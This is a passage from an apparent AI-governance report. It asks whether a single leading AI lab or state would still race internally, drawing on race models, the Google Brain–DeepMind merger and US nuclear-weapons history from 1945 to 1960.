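People who disagree about what is best can still have preferences similar enough for the group to decide as one, if they all see the options along the same scale. The encyclopedia cites empirical work that found discussion sometimes helps with this. A lab could probably get its managers to think about speed in this way. Doing the same for a whole government would be much harder, because a single AI decision can involve defence, trade and jobs.

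A strong shared goal can bring preferences closer together. In a leading lab or state, that goal is most likely to be beating a rival, which unites people behind going faster. It may also weaken once the leader is safely ahead, which is when the leader is supposed to slow down. A serious accident might unite people behind caution instead, but nobody can count on one happening in time. People who share a goal can also still disagree about whether a model is safe, as the three directors showed.

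Changing what happens by default when people disagree is easier than changing their goals. Before anyone knows which model or whose budget a slowdown would affect, a leader could decide that its largest training runs will stop on a fixed date unless the safety, commercial and product heads all agree to renew them.

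## Does racing start again inside the leader?

Suppose three labs merge into one organisation that nobody outside can catch. The researchers now have the same employer, but each group still has its own half-finished model, and the organisation will probably release only one of them. The groups whose models are not chosen may lose their chips, budget and best colleagues to the group whose model is, so they could all have much the same reasons to hurry as before. Forethought's note on a single Western project raises this possibility but does not develop it. How serious it is depends largely on how much a team loses when another team's model is chosen.

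### A model of racing teams

The standard argument for merging comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models several teams competing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and *μ*, then chooses a safety level *s* from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Capability mostly decides the race when *μ* is large, but a team can gain a lot by lowering *s* when *μ* is small.

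A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI is safe, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if another team builds a safe AI, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All *n* teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning rather than losing is worth *se* to the team, because with probability *s* the AI works and the team gets 1 instead of 1 − *e*. But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it has added *ε* to the risk of disaster for nothing. It stops cutting corners when the gain equals the cost:

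(*ε*/*μ*) × *se* = *ε*/*n*, which gives *s* = *μ*/(*en*)

If *μ* is at least as large as *en*, every team takes full precautions. With *μ* = 1 and *e* = 1, five teams each choose a safety level of one-fifth, and the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. Two teams each choose one-half, and the chance falls to 50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging groups to merge.

They found one exception, which occurs when each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals than to beat one. If skill also matters a great deal, having more teams can be slightly safer. With *μ* = 4 and *e* = 0.5, their formula gives a 4.7 per cent chance of disaster for two teams and 4.0 per cent for five.

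### From companies to divisions

If the teams are divisions of one organisation, enmity is what a division loses when a sister division wins. In the formula above, the number of teams and their enmity matter only through their product, *en*. A merger can make the race safer by leaving fewer teams or by making them care less about which of them wins. If it does neither, the risk does not change.

Suppose five labs with an enmity of 1 become five divisions of one company. If the divisions care so little about which of them wins that enmity falls to 0.2, then *en* falls from 5 to 1 and (with *μ* = 1) the risk of disaster falls from 80 per cent to zero. If careers and budgets still depend heavily on winning, enmity might fall only to 0.6 and the risk to 67 per cent. In that case, the merger would reduce racing but not end it.

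Divisions also tend to know more about each other than companies do. When every team knows every capability, the most capable team always wins. If the top team has safety level *s* and a lead of *Δ* over the runner-up, the runner-up can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *Δ*, which would give it an expected payoff of about *s* − *Δ*. If it lets the top team win, it gets *s*(1 − *e*). It therefore stays behind as long as *Δ* is at least *se*, so the top team can keep its safety level as high as *Δ*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1, without being overtaken.

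The argument for a single leader is that a larger lead allows more safety. But inside a merged organisation, the relevant lead is the gap between its two best divisions. They may share chips and code and be almost level, even if the organisation is years ahead of everyone else. With a gap of 0.1 and an enmity of 0.5, the winning division chooses a safety level of only 0.2.

The model probably exaggerates how sharply being careful reduces a team's chance of winning, because it assumes that a team with the slightest advantage wins for certain. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, assumes instead that a slightly better team wins only slightly more often. This usually makes the race safer, since teams gain less by cutting corners. Letting teams see each other's capabilities can then help, because teams that turn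 out to be far apart compete less. But enmity between teams still raises the risk. The risk also rises when the overall danger depends more on the losers' work, because each team then leaves some of the care to others. This last condition may well apply inside a lab, where staff might go on using an AI model that the company decided not to release.

### Two teams and one safety check

A simpler example, made up for this report, shows how the size of the prize changes what teams do. Two teams in one lab compete to have their model chosen, and each can skip a safety check to save time. Skipping raises a team's chance of being chosen from 50 to 80 per cent if the other team does the check, and from 20 to 50 per cent if the other team also skips it. If the lab chooses a model whose team skipped the check, there is a 2 per cent chance that the model causes an accident, in which case each team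 would lose 100. Each team's expected loss from that choice is therefore 2.

Let *V* be what being chosen is worth to a team. If the other team does the check, skipping pays when

0.8*V* − (0.8 × 2) > 0.5*V*, so *V* > 1.6/0.3, or about 5.3

If the other team skips, skipping pays when

0.5*V* − 2 > 0.2*V* − (0.8 × 2), so *V* > 0.4/0.3, or about 1.3

The second threshold is lower because a team that skips checks adds less risk when the other team has also skipped them. Skipping alone raises the chance that the lab picks an unchecked model from 0 to 80 per cent, but if the other team has skipped too, the chance rises only from 80 to 100 per cent.

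A team's expected result for three values of the prize is:

| Value of being chosen | Neither skips | Only this team skips | Only the other skips | Both skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 6.4 | 0.4 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | −1.2 | −1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.8 | −1.4 | −1.5 |

When the prize is 10, each team does better by skipping the check, whatever the other team does. Both therefore skip it and expect 3 each, although they would expect 5 each if both did the check. When the prize is 1, neither team skips it.

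When the prize is 2, each team skips its check only if it expects the other to skip. If a team thinks the other will skip with probability *q*, skipping is the better choice when 0.3*V* is greater than 1.6 − 1.2*q*. With a prize of 2, the team has to be more than 83 per cent sure that its rival is skipping. With a prize of 4, it has to be only a little more than 33 per cent sure, so a rumour might be enough to make it skip. In this range, managers can stop the race by showing each team that the other has done its check, without changing what the teams want.

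All of this counts only what the teams would lose. An accident might also hurt many people outside the lab, and teams that took that harm fully into account would have even less reason to skip.

### Promotions, budgets and chips

Many organisations set up prizes of this kind on purpose. In a 1981 paper, the economists Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen analysed pay as a tournament. A firm often finds it easier to see which of two workers did better than to measure what each produced, so it gives the better one a promotion and a higher wage. Each worker then puts in effort until

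cost of a little more effort = (winner's pay − loser's pay) × increase in the chance of winning

Effort therefore depends on the gap in pay and on how much the result depends on luck. This is a problem for safety because the gap rewards anything that improves a worker's rank. A head of research who will become chief scientist if her model ships first has a reason to work late, but also to skip a test if her boss won't notice.

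Luck makes racing less attractive here, as it does in the work of Emery and colleagues. Suppose skipping the check changed a team's chances by only 10 percentage points instead of 30, perhaps because the lab judged models on many things besides speed. The two prize thresholds would rise, one from 5.3 to 12 and the other from 1.3 to 8. With a prize of 10, a team would then skip the check only if it thought the other team was likely to skip it too.

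Budgets and computing power are prizes too, and divisions can put a lot of effort into winning them. In Gordon Tullock's standard economic model of such a contest, a division's chance of winning equals its share of the total effort. Two equal divisions would together put in effort worth half the prize, and five would put in effort worth 80 per cent of it. In a lab, much of this effort might go into impressive demonstrations and benchmark scores. Winning more chips this year also makes it easier to produce the better AI model next year, so the prize may be worth more than one year's budget.

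### Google Brain and DeepMind

Google had two such teams for nine years. *Google chief scientist Jeff Dean* (Goldman, 2024) recounts that Dean cofounded Google Brain in 2011 and that Google bought the London company DeepMind in 2014. Brain belonged to Google Research, while DeepMind was a separate unit of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and tried to secure more independence from Google. The Next Web reported that the two teams "had developed an internal rivalry" by the time they merged in April 2023.

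Dean has since described what this meant in practice, in an interview published by The Transcript Desk as *Gemini co-leads on project origins and what's next*. He was helping to run PaLM, a set of large models, while Oriol Vinyals led similar work at DeepMind. The research teams "weren't really collaborating", and they divided Google's computing power between them. Dean wrote a half-page memo calling this silly. He had argued for the merger and was speaking in a Google interview, so he had reason to portray the old arrangement as wasteful. But DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, also says computing power was the problem, telling Lichtenberg (2026) in *Google Gemini boss describes working with founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin* that even Google did not have enough for two frontier projects.

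None of these accounts shows either team skipping a safety check to beat the other. The problems they describe are duplicated work and divided resources. There were complaints about cut corners at the time of the merger, but *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) reports that workers blamed the rush to catch up with ChatGPT, the chatbot of Google's rival OpenAI. The case is therefore good evidence that rival teams can last for years inside one company, but it doesn't show that the rivalry makes them careless.

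The merger put Hassabis in charge of a combined unit, Google DeepMind, and made Dean chief scientist. In the announcement (Pichai and Hassabis, *Google DeepMind*), Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the merger would help the company build more capable systems "more safely and responsibly" and would also speed up progress. Hassabis's memo to his staff, which Google DeepMind (2023) published, called for greater speed and simpler decisions.

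Later in 2023, The Information reported that the teams were still settling differences over issues ranging from remote work to code, and Palazzolo, in *Google Gemini's Strength May Be Its Greatest Weakness*, called the merger a "forced marriage". But the merger replaced several competing models with one, Gemini, and in 2024 Dean said that Google was pooling its computing power for a single large effort. Pichai also combined the teams that ran Google's machine-learning infrastructure, partly for "smarter compute allocation", as he wrote in *Building for our AI future*.

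Some of the old division remained. In August 2026 Hassabis gave up the chief executive's job and Dean left the company. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who works at Google's headquarters in Mountain View, California, took over daily operations. In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), three DeepMind engineers said that power was moving from London to Mountain View. A Google spokesperson denied this and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its autonomy in research. One of the engineers said that when something at Google does badly, the company usually responds with a huge reorganisation and a reallocation of computing power. If staff expect that, a team that looks slow has reason to fear losing its chips. The newsletter SemiAnalysis gave poor allocation of computing power as one reason it no longer counts DeepMind as a frontier lab, though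 that is an analyst's opinion.

So after 2023, people at Google had less reason to compete over whose model would win, but they could still compete over who would run the one model. This second kind of competition is probably less dangerous, because a manager who wants control of Gemini to move to California has no obvious reason to skip a test, unless control goes to whoever promises the earliest release.

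The timing of the merger fits the single-leader argument less well. Google kept two separate teams during years when, in Pichai's words, they were "leading the entire industry", and merged them within months of ChatGPT's release. A leader with no serious rival would not feel that pressure and could let its teams go on duplicating each other's work. This is only one company, but it suggests that competition from outside an organisation can persuade its boss to end the rivalry inside.

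### What a boss can do that a market cannot

Economists who study why firms exist would still expect a merger to help. Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that using a market has costs, such as finding a partner and negotiating a contract, and that a firm avoids some of them because a manager can tell a worker to move to another department. Oliver Williamson later applied this to disputes. Two companies can take a dispute to court, but a court will generally refuse to hear one between two divisions of one company, so their boss makes the final decision. Williamson also observed that firms usually tie rewards less closely to results than markets do.

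In the two-team example, a boss could give the losing team 80 per cent of what the winner gets. The value of being chosen would fall from 10 to 2, and neither team would skip its checks unless it strongly suspected the other of skipping. The boss could also leave the prize at 10 and punish skipping. To deter a team even when it knows its rival has skipped, the expected penalty must exceed (0.3 × 10) − 0.4, or 2.6. If inspectors catch half of all skipped checks, the penalty itself must exceed 5.2, about half the prize. Rival companies have no authority to do this to each other. Pichai could put Brain and DeepMind under one head, but he had no power to include OpenAI.

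This reply is probably enough to show that a merged lab can race less than separate ones. Whether it does race less depends on what the boss wants. Lazear and Rosen's logic implies that a smaller prize also reduces effort, so a boss in a hurry will be reluctant to shrink it. Williamson himself counted competition between divisions for head office's money among the strengths of large firms. A leader with a long lead can more easily accept some loss of effort, which is a point in favour of having such a leader. But the boss still has to find out which teams skipped their checks, often from the teams themselves.

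The boss also doesn't control every reward. Nolan reports that in one week in June 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer, one of Gemini's leaders, to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. If other labs will pay a fortune for the people who built the winning model, equal bonuses inside the lab will not do much to calm an internal race. A single leader would have less of this problem, since its researchers would have fewer places to go.

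If the leader is a state, its head controls even fewer of the prizes that rivals inside it compete for. An American president can give orders to the armed services and the nuclear weapons laboratories, which have long competed with one another, but Congress approves their budgets.

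## How unified was the United States when it alone had the bomb?

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested one, and it stayed well ahead for more than another decade. No state has come closer to the position a single AI leader would hold. The president's orders bound the armed services, and a 1946 law put all atomic weapons in civilian hands. But American scientists, officials, laboratories and armed services disagreed about who should keep the bombs, whether to build much bigger ones, and who would drop them.

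According to declassified government totals, the United States had two bombs at the end of 1945, 299 in 1950 and 18,638 in 1960. The stockpile doubled about every 20 months during the 1950s. Outside estimates give the Soviet Union roughly 1,600 weapons in 1960, so the United States was still far ahead. The American government was divided, and its quarrels help to explain the size of the stockpile, though a united government might also have wanted that many weapons.

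### Secrecy and dissent in the wartime project

General Leslie Groves, the army engineer who ran the Manhattan Project from 1942, controlled it partly by trying to limit what each person knew to what their job required. Most workers at the uranium plants in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, learned that they had been helping to make a bomb only when the United States dropped one on Hiroshima. Because they didn't know the project's purpose, they couldn't argue about whether it should continue, and Groves didn't need their agreement to keep them working.

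He could not run the whole project this way. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the design laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, insisted that his physicists be free to discuss each other's work, because they could not solve the design problems otherwise. Scientists at Los Alamos and at the project's Chicago laboratory knew what they were building, and some of them objected.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team at Los Alamos, had joined because he feared a German bomb. He left at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build one. In June 1945 seven Chicago scientists, led by James Franck, urged the War Department to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on a city. They warned that a surprise attack would start an arms race. In July the physicist Leo Szilard and 69 colleagues signed a petition asking President Truman not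 to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. When the Chicago laboratory polled 150 of its scientists that month, only 15 per cent chose to use the bomb in the most militarily effective way.

Dissent among the scientists did not change the outcome. A panel of four senior physicists, including Oppenheimer, told the War Department they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. Szilard's petition had to pass through Groves's office, and Truman probably never saw it. Rotblat later said he had to promise not to tell his colleagues why he was leaving the project.

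The Manhattan Project had weak unity, in that it kept to its main decision although many members disagreed. It managed this partly because the dissenters could not easily reach the president and, by the summer of 1945, controlled nothing he needed. Secrecy did not stop Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist who also disagreed with American policy, from giving the bomb's design to the Soviet Union.

Secrecy also made the monopoly less useful to those meant to exploit it. *The Evolution of U.S. Strategic Command and Control and Warning, 1945-1972* (Wainstein, Cremeans and colleagues, 1975), a history written for the Department of Defense, reports that in 1945–46 the Army's air arm had only a few planes that could carry the bomb and six men who could arm it. Its planners knew too little about the weapon to plan around it. As late as December 1951, two American generals discussed showing Dwight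 Eisenhower some of the stockpile figures and decided against it, even though, as NATO's commander in Europe, he had to judge which targets mattered.

### Who kept the bombs

In 1946 Congress put a new civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), in charge of making and keeping atomic weapons. The armed services had to plan for atomic war with bombs they did not hold. According to Wellerstein's *The Custody Dispute Over the Bomb* (2012), officers could not even look at an empty bomb casing without a full FBI investigation.

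In July 1948, during the Soviet blockade of Berlin, Secretary of Defense James Forrestal asked Truman to hand the bombs to the military. Forrestal argued that crews needed to know the weapon they would use, that it should be stored near the planes, and that divided responsibility could cause fatal confusion in a surprise attack. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, replied that the bomb was not just another weapon and that its use raised questions only a president could settle. Truman sided with Lilienthal. He had already told Forrestal that he did not want "some dashing lieutenant-colonel" to decide when to drop a bomb.

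The quarrels between the services may have helped the civilians. That May, Truman had given the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the heads of the services) written reprimands because Forrestal could not get them to follow instructions. James Webb, the budget director, who was in the room, told Lilienthal afterwards that it would be "a terrible prospect" to give atomic bombs to such "competing, jealous, insubordinate Services". Lilienthal recorded this himself and had every reason to welcome it, but the reprimands suggest that Truman was annoyed too. Truman also had an election coming, and told Forrestal that they could revisit the question after it.

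Truman and Eisenhower, his successor, then gave way in small steps. Early bombs came apart into a nuclear core and a much larger non-nuclear assembly, so a president could transfer one without the other. Truman let the military have 90 of the assemblies in June 1950, for training. After the Korean War began later that month, he let the Air Force store assemblies in Britain, while the cores stayed in the United States. In April 1951 he transferred nine complete bombs, and Wellerstein notes that he did not consult the AEC first. Wainstein and colleagues give the number of weapons that each side held in each year:

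| Year | AEC | Department of Defense | Military share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948 | 56 | 0 | 0% |
| 1953 | 1,152 | 9 | 1% |
| 1954 | 1,463 | 167 | 10% |
| 1956 | 2,262 | 1,358 | 38% |
| 1958 | 3,385 | 4,017 | 54% |
| 1959 | 3,968 | 8,337 | 68% |

By 1961 the AEC held less than a tenth of the stockpile. *Memorandum from Belk to Bundy, May 15* passes on a summary for President Kennedy's staff that describes how little civilian custody had already come to mean. Under a 1956 agreement, the AEC could appoint military officers as its "custodians". The AEC also wanted the services to train with dummies, because it worried that taking real weapons on exercises might cause an accidental nuclear explosion. The Joint Chiefs thought the safety features were good enough. Eisenhower approved the military's proposal in November 1960, on condition that the AEC received reports.

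No general seized a bomb, and a president approved every large transfer of custody, so there is some merit in Krasner's reply to Allison that presidents get the bureaucracy they choose. Wellerstein finds no single decision that ended civilian custody. He gives three causes that reinforced each other: the Soviet Union had acquired the bomb, later commissioners fought less hard for civilian custody than Lilienthal had, and engineers began building weapons whose cores could not be removed. He adds that the engineers could have designed the weapons differently if civilian custody had still been the priority.

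A safeguard of this kind is hard to keep because its opponents can ask again. If presidents refuse nine requests in ten and never reverse a transfer, the chance that they refuse ten requests in a row is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. After losing in 1948, the military could come back with a smaller request, and the AEC would keep all of the bombs only if every request was refused. By 1957 Eisenhower had issued directives that let field commanders use nuclear weapons in certain situations without asking him, so an officer might make the decision that Truman had wanted to keep for himself.

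### Whether to build the hydrogen bomb

The government had argued over who controlled its existing weapons. After the Soviet test in 1949, it also had to decide whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the "Super". An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic bomb to make light atoms fuse. The Super would be 100 to 1,000 times as powerful as the bomb that destroyed Hiroshima.

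The AEC's panel of scientific advisers, the General Advisory Committee (1949), met at the end of October with Oppenheimer in the chair. All eight members present opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Six wanted an unqualified commitment not to build it, and wrote that it might become "a weapon of genocide". Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a pledge not to build it. The committee's members were not trying to slow the whole nuclear programme, since in the same report they asked for more atomic explosive and more effort on small battlefield weapons.

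The commissioners split three to two. Lilienthal sent Truman their views on 9 November in *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949). Lilienthal, Sumner Pike and Henry Smyth advised against the weapon. Gordon Dean and Lewis Strauss wanted to try secret talks with the Soviet Union first and to build it if the talks failed. Smyth also argued that the government could reverse a decision not to build more easily than a decision to go ahead at full speed.

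The other side included the physicist Edward Teller, who had worked on fusion since 1942, the Joint Chiefs, and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and had written the law that created the AEC. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (1949) told Forrestal's successor, Louis Johnson, that it would be "intolerable" for the Soviet Union to have the weapon alone. Strauss, who believed that his memo to his colleagues had started the debate, made his case to Truman separately. In *Letter to President Harry S Truman*, Strauss (1949) pointed out that in June 1945 a scientific panel including some of the present advisers had recommended research on the same weapon.

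Much of the dispute was about facts that nobody could yet check:

| Question | Case against building | Case for building |
|---|---|---|
| How soon could it work? | Better than even odds within five years (General Advisory Committee) | About two years (Strauss), or early 1952 (McMahon) |
| How close were the Soviets? | Not certain to have one within ten years (General Advisory Committee) | Possibly near completion (Strauss) |
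| Would it add military strength? | Existing bombs were enough to retaliate (General Advisory Committee) | One large hydrogen bomb could equal 143 atomic bombs (McMahon) |

Even the figure of 143 depended on the target. It was based on a bomb that could destroy 1,000 square miles, and McMahon conceded that Moscow covered only about 120. He argued that the bomb could also destroy fleets, armies and scattered airfields, and that a bomber could miss by ten miles and still destroy its target.

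More information could in principle have settled these points, but not the moral disagreement. The advisers thought a weapon with no upper limit on its power was morally different from an atomic bomb, while McMahon saw no moral difference between one huge explosion and many smaller ones that did the same damage. Bendor and Hammond distinguish conflict over beliefs from conflict over goals, but the two were hard to separate in this debate. The people who most disliked the weapon also tended to think it would be difficult to build and of little use, and its supporters tended to think the opposite.

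The two sides also disagreed about which choice was the default. The advisers saw building the Super as a new step that needed a strong justification. McMahon wrote that the AEC had already planned to have such a weapon by about 1958 and that nobody in authority had protested, so giving it up would be the change. He also wondered what Los Alamos would do after a few years if it could not work on fusion.

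Truman had little time to decide, because the AEC had warned him that McMahon's committee would probably act within weeks and that the public would soon hear about the weapon anyway. He announced his decision on 31 January 1950. In *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb*, Truman (1950) said he had directed the AEC "to continue its work on all forms of atomic weapons", including the hydrogen bomb, and the word "continue" made it sound as if nothing had changed.

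The case for a single leader depends on somebody being willing to forgo a powerful technology while still ahead. The General Advisory Committee proposed forgoing the hydrogen bomb when the United States had about 200 atomic bombs and the Soviet Union had only just tested its first. A majority of the Atomic Energy Commission agreed, but they lost to people who feared that the lead was disappearing. If Truman had sided with the committee, he would have had to defend the decision repeatedly against Congress and the Joint Chiefs, much as he had to defend civilian custody of the bombs.

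Once Truman had decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb, the government kept to his decision. Los Alamos tested the first full hydrogen bomb on 1 November 1952. In 1954 the AEC revoked Oppenheimer's security clearance after a hearing at which a lawyer questioned him closely about his earlier advice. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* quotes him admitting that his committee had opposed the programme itself, not only a crash effort. The charges went well beyond the hydrogen bomb, but other advisers could see that an unwelcome opinion might be used against them years later.

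### A second laboratory

Teller thought Los Alamos was working too slowly on fusion and asked for a rival laboratory. The General Advisory Committee opposed the idea, but Teller had allies in Congress and the Air Force. In September 1952 the AEC opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California. The two laboratories competed even though the federal government paid for both and the University of California ran both under contract.

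Livermore started badly. Within weeks of its opening, Los Alamos tested a hydrogen bomb without Livermore's help. Livermore's first two test devices, in the spring of 1953, both fizzled, and one failed to destroy all of the steel tower that held it. Its first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, produced about a tenth of the expected yield. A company might have closed a second research division with results like these, but Livermore had patrons who wanted a competitor to Los Alamos, and it survived.

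The fullest study of the rivalry is Sybil Francis's doctoral thesis, *Warhead politics*. Francis asks why two laboratories with essentially the same mission went about it so differently. Her explanation includes the military's demand for weapons, Congress's support for competition, Livermore's position as the newcomer, and an informal rule that the laboratories should not duplicate each other's work. The rule probably redirected the rivalry more than it reduced it, because a newcomer that is not allowed to copy its rival's bombs has to offer the armed services bombs they don't yet have.

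The same pressure could lead to good ideas. In 1956 the Navy wanted to fire missiles from submarines, but existing warheads were too heavy for any missile small enough to fit in one. Teller promised that Livermore could make a light enough warhead within a few years, while Los Alamos was more cautious. Livermore kept the promise, and the Navy got Polaris, a missile it could hide at sea. By Schelling's reasoning, a force that could survive a first strike made war less likely.

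The evidence that competition made warheads safer is more mixed. In the 1950s the laboratories worked on designs that would not produce a nuclear explosion if an accident set off the conventional explosive at one point. Livermore's Swan device, tested in 1956, was an early example. But both laboratories feared accidents, so they had a reason to do this work whether or not they were rivals. In the 1960s engineers also found that corrosion in the safety mechanism of Livermore's Polaris warhead could have stopped many of the warheads from working.

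Competition gave each laboratory a reason to look for faults in the other's designs. Washington Monthly quotes the anthropologist Hugh Gusterson, who has studied both, as saying that he would go to Los Alamos to hear what was wrong with a Livermore project. The magazine also reports that at the end of the Cold War, Livermore's scientists reviewed the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, and wrongly concluded that it was unsafe, which offended Los Alamos. Even so, a second group of experts who can understand a classified design and have no reason to protect it may be worth an occasional false alarm.

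### Three services and the same targets

The armed services had more at stake in their rivalry than the laboratories did. In the late 1940s only the Air Force could deliver atomic bombs, through its Strategic Air Command (SAC), and this threatened to leave the Navy with little part in a major war. The Navy planned a giant aircraft carrier whose planes could carry the bomb, but Defense Secretary Louis Johnson cancelled it in April 1949, days after work on it had begun. That October, naval officers criticized the Air Force's B-36 bomber and the idea of winning a war by atomic bombing before a House committee. The committee heard 36 witnesses over about two weeks, according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Newspapers called it the "revolt of the admirals", and the Navy's top officer lost his job.

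The admirals' criticism of the bombing plans had some merit. In 1948, the Secretary of the Air Force assured Forrestal that Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force's chief of staff, was "absolutely certain" his crews could drop the bomb when and where they wanted. In April 1949, Truman asked the Joint Chiefs how likely the bombers were to get through and what the attack would achieve. Wainstein and colleagues report that the chiefs, who had already been arguing about how to carry out such a study, passed it to a new evaluation group but did not formally assign it until September. The chiefs told the group to leave out the effect on the Soviet Union's military strength and will to fight. A separate committee of officers had studied that question in May and doubted that bombing alone would make the Soviet Union surrender.

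When Truman asked about his country's main weapon, the people who knew most about it had budgets that depended on the answer. The evaluation group reported in February 1950, ten months after his request. It found that supply shortages and the expected loss of bombers ruled out the full offensive. The atomic part might be possible, but only with secure overseas bases and nearly all of the military's transport planes.

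Despite its objections, the Navy still wanted atomic bombs of its own. Atomic explosive was scarce for the first few years, but production grew after 1950, and each service could then have its own weapons. By 1952 the Navy said that all its new attack planes could carry atomic bombs. The Air Force had reluctantly agreed to let the Navy keep bomb assemblies on an aircraft carrier, but opposed storing more at sea unless the Strategic Air Command controlled the ships. In 1951 the Air Force had decided to make all its own combat aircraft able to carry atomic weapons within three years.

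The services now had several separate nuclear forces aimed at the same country. In 1952 the Joint Chiefs set up centres in England and Japan to compare plans, and staff there found as many as four commanders scheduling attacks on one target. In a May 1953 exercise, crews took 39½ hours from the start of the simulated war to drop the first simulated bombs in support of NATO, mostly because they were waiting for nuclear material. By that summer the commanders were together requesting more weapons than the stockpile held. The Joint Chiefs could have reduced the requests by deciding who would attack each duplicated target, but they kept postponing that decision and in 1954 agreed on some general principles instead.

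This kind of duplication can greatly increase the number of weapons a country thinks it needs. If each weapon has a 70 per cent chance of destroying its target and planners want to be at least 90 per cent sure, two weapons are enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.3², or 91 per cent. But if four commanders each want to be 90 per cent sure and none relies on the others, they will ask for eight weapons. The six extra weapons raise the chance of success by less than nine percentage points, to 1 − 0.3⁸, or more than 99.99 per cent.

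The services duplicated missiles as well. In 1955 the Defense Department approved two with a range of about 1,500 miles, the Air Force's Thor and the Army's Jupiter. In 1956 Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson ruled that the Air Force would operate all land-based missiles of that range, but work on Jupiter continued. The Air Force ended up with both, and put Thors in Britain and Jupiters in Italy and Turkey. The Navy had begun as the Army's partner on Jupiter but left to build Polaris, partly because Jupiter's liquid fuel was dangerous on a submarine.

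Polaris made the coordination problem too large to put off. In 1960 Eisenhower approved a joint target-planning staff at SAC's headquarters in Omaha, led by SAC's commander. The Navy objected that this would give the Air Force control of its submarines, but it sent officers to take part. By December the staff had produced the country's first single plan for nuclear war. Wainstein and colleagues call the creation of the staff a major step forward after a decade of dissatisfaction. It did make the services much less likely to get in each other's way, but it did not make the attack any smaller. Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, visited Omaha and reported that the plan still assigned far more weapons than the targets required.

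### How much of the arsenal came from rivalry?

Nobody can say exactly how many of the 18,638 weapons were built because of the Soviet threat and how many because of rivalry between the services. The threat was real, and it explains the timing of the build-up better than rivalry does, because the services had fought just as bitterly between 1945 and 1949, when the arsenal was small. McMahon complained that atomic weapons had received only about one-fortieth of military spending since 1945. Production expanded sharply after the Soviet test and the outbreak of war in Korea. David Rosenberg, the leading historian of the build-up, explains in an overview published by the U.S. Navy that Western countries increasingly relied on nuclear weapons to defend themselves against both conventional and nuclear Soviet forces. Nuclear weapons were also cheaper than large armies, which appealed to Eisenhower.

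Rivalry is more useful for explaining why the growth went so far. *The Origins of Overkill* (Rosenberg 1983) gives SAC's planning a central role. Better intelligence produced longer lists of targets, SAC turned the lists into requests for bombers and bombs, and Eisenhower worried about the result without stopping it. SAC also had money at stake. The Cato Institute (2013) calculates that the Air Force's budget rose from $11.5 billion in 1954 to $18.6 billion in 1960, an increase of about a quarter after inflation, under a strategy that favoured its bombers.

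Some of the excess had nothing to do with rivalry. The sociologist Lynn Eden has argued that American planners calculated the damage from a bomb's blast but left out the fires, which they thought too hard to predict. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) collects documents on the question that were newly released at the time. Planners who leave out fire damage will ask for more bombs, however well the services get along. This is closer to Allison's organisational routines than to a contest between factions, and a more unified military could have made the same mistake in all its plans at once.

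Rivalry also produced the strongest official argument for a smaller arsenal. In the late 1950s the Navy's leaders argued that a limited number of missiles on submarines, which an enemy could not find, could deter an attack, so the country did not need thousands of bombers and land-based missiles. The Navy had an obvious interest in this argument, but a president who wanted to question SAC's requests needed help from people with expertise and security clearances, which the Navy had. The 1960 plan replaced the competing figures a president could previously compare with a single set, worked out mainly under SAC's direction.

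### Limits of the comparison

A single AI leader might be in a stronger position than the United States was. During its monopoly, the country had few bombs and could not use them quickly. Wellerstein writes that in 1947 it had explosive for 13 bombs, none of them ready, and would have needed weeks to launch an attack. According to a 1948 planning paper, only two teams could assemble the weapons, and each needed 24 to 36 hours per bomb. This scarcity limited how far the armed services could race each other, even if they wanted to. Atomic bombs also could not help anyone design better ones, whereas an AI system may speed up AI research, which might make one faction's small advantage grow much faster.

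The more serious difficulty is that the Americans always had a rival in mind. The Franck Report predicted an arms race before the first bomb had exploded, and by 1948 the military was writing detailed plans for bombing Soviet cities. Officials usually overestimated how long the monopoly would last, and McMahon put the error at three years. Almost every argument for going faster, from Forrestal's case for custody to Truman's decision on the hydrogen bomb, was based on what the Soviet Union had done or might do. If nobody had been able to catch up, Truman might have found it much easier to refuse.

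Having no rival could also have made the quarrels worse. Fear of the Soviet Union gave the services a reason to accept a joint war plan, and without that fear they might have had even less reason to cooperate. The American record cannot show which effect would have been stronger, because officials in Washington expected the Soviet Union to get a bomb even during the four years when it had none.

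## Does a leading government pursue one AI policy?

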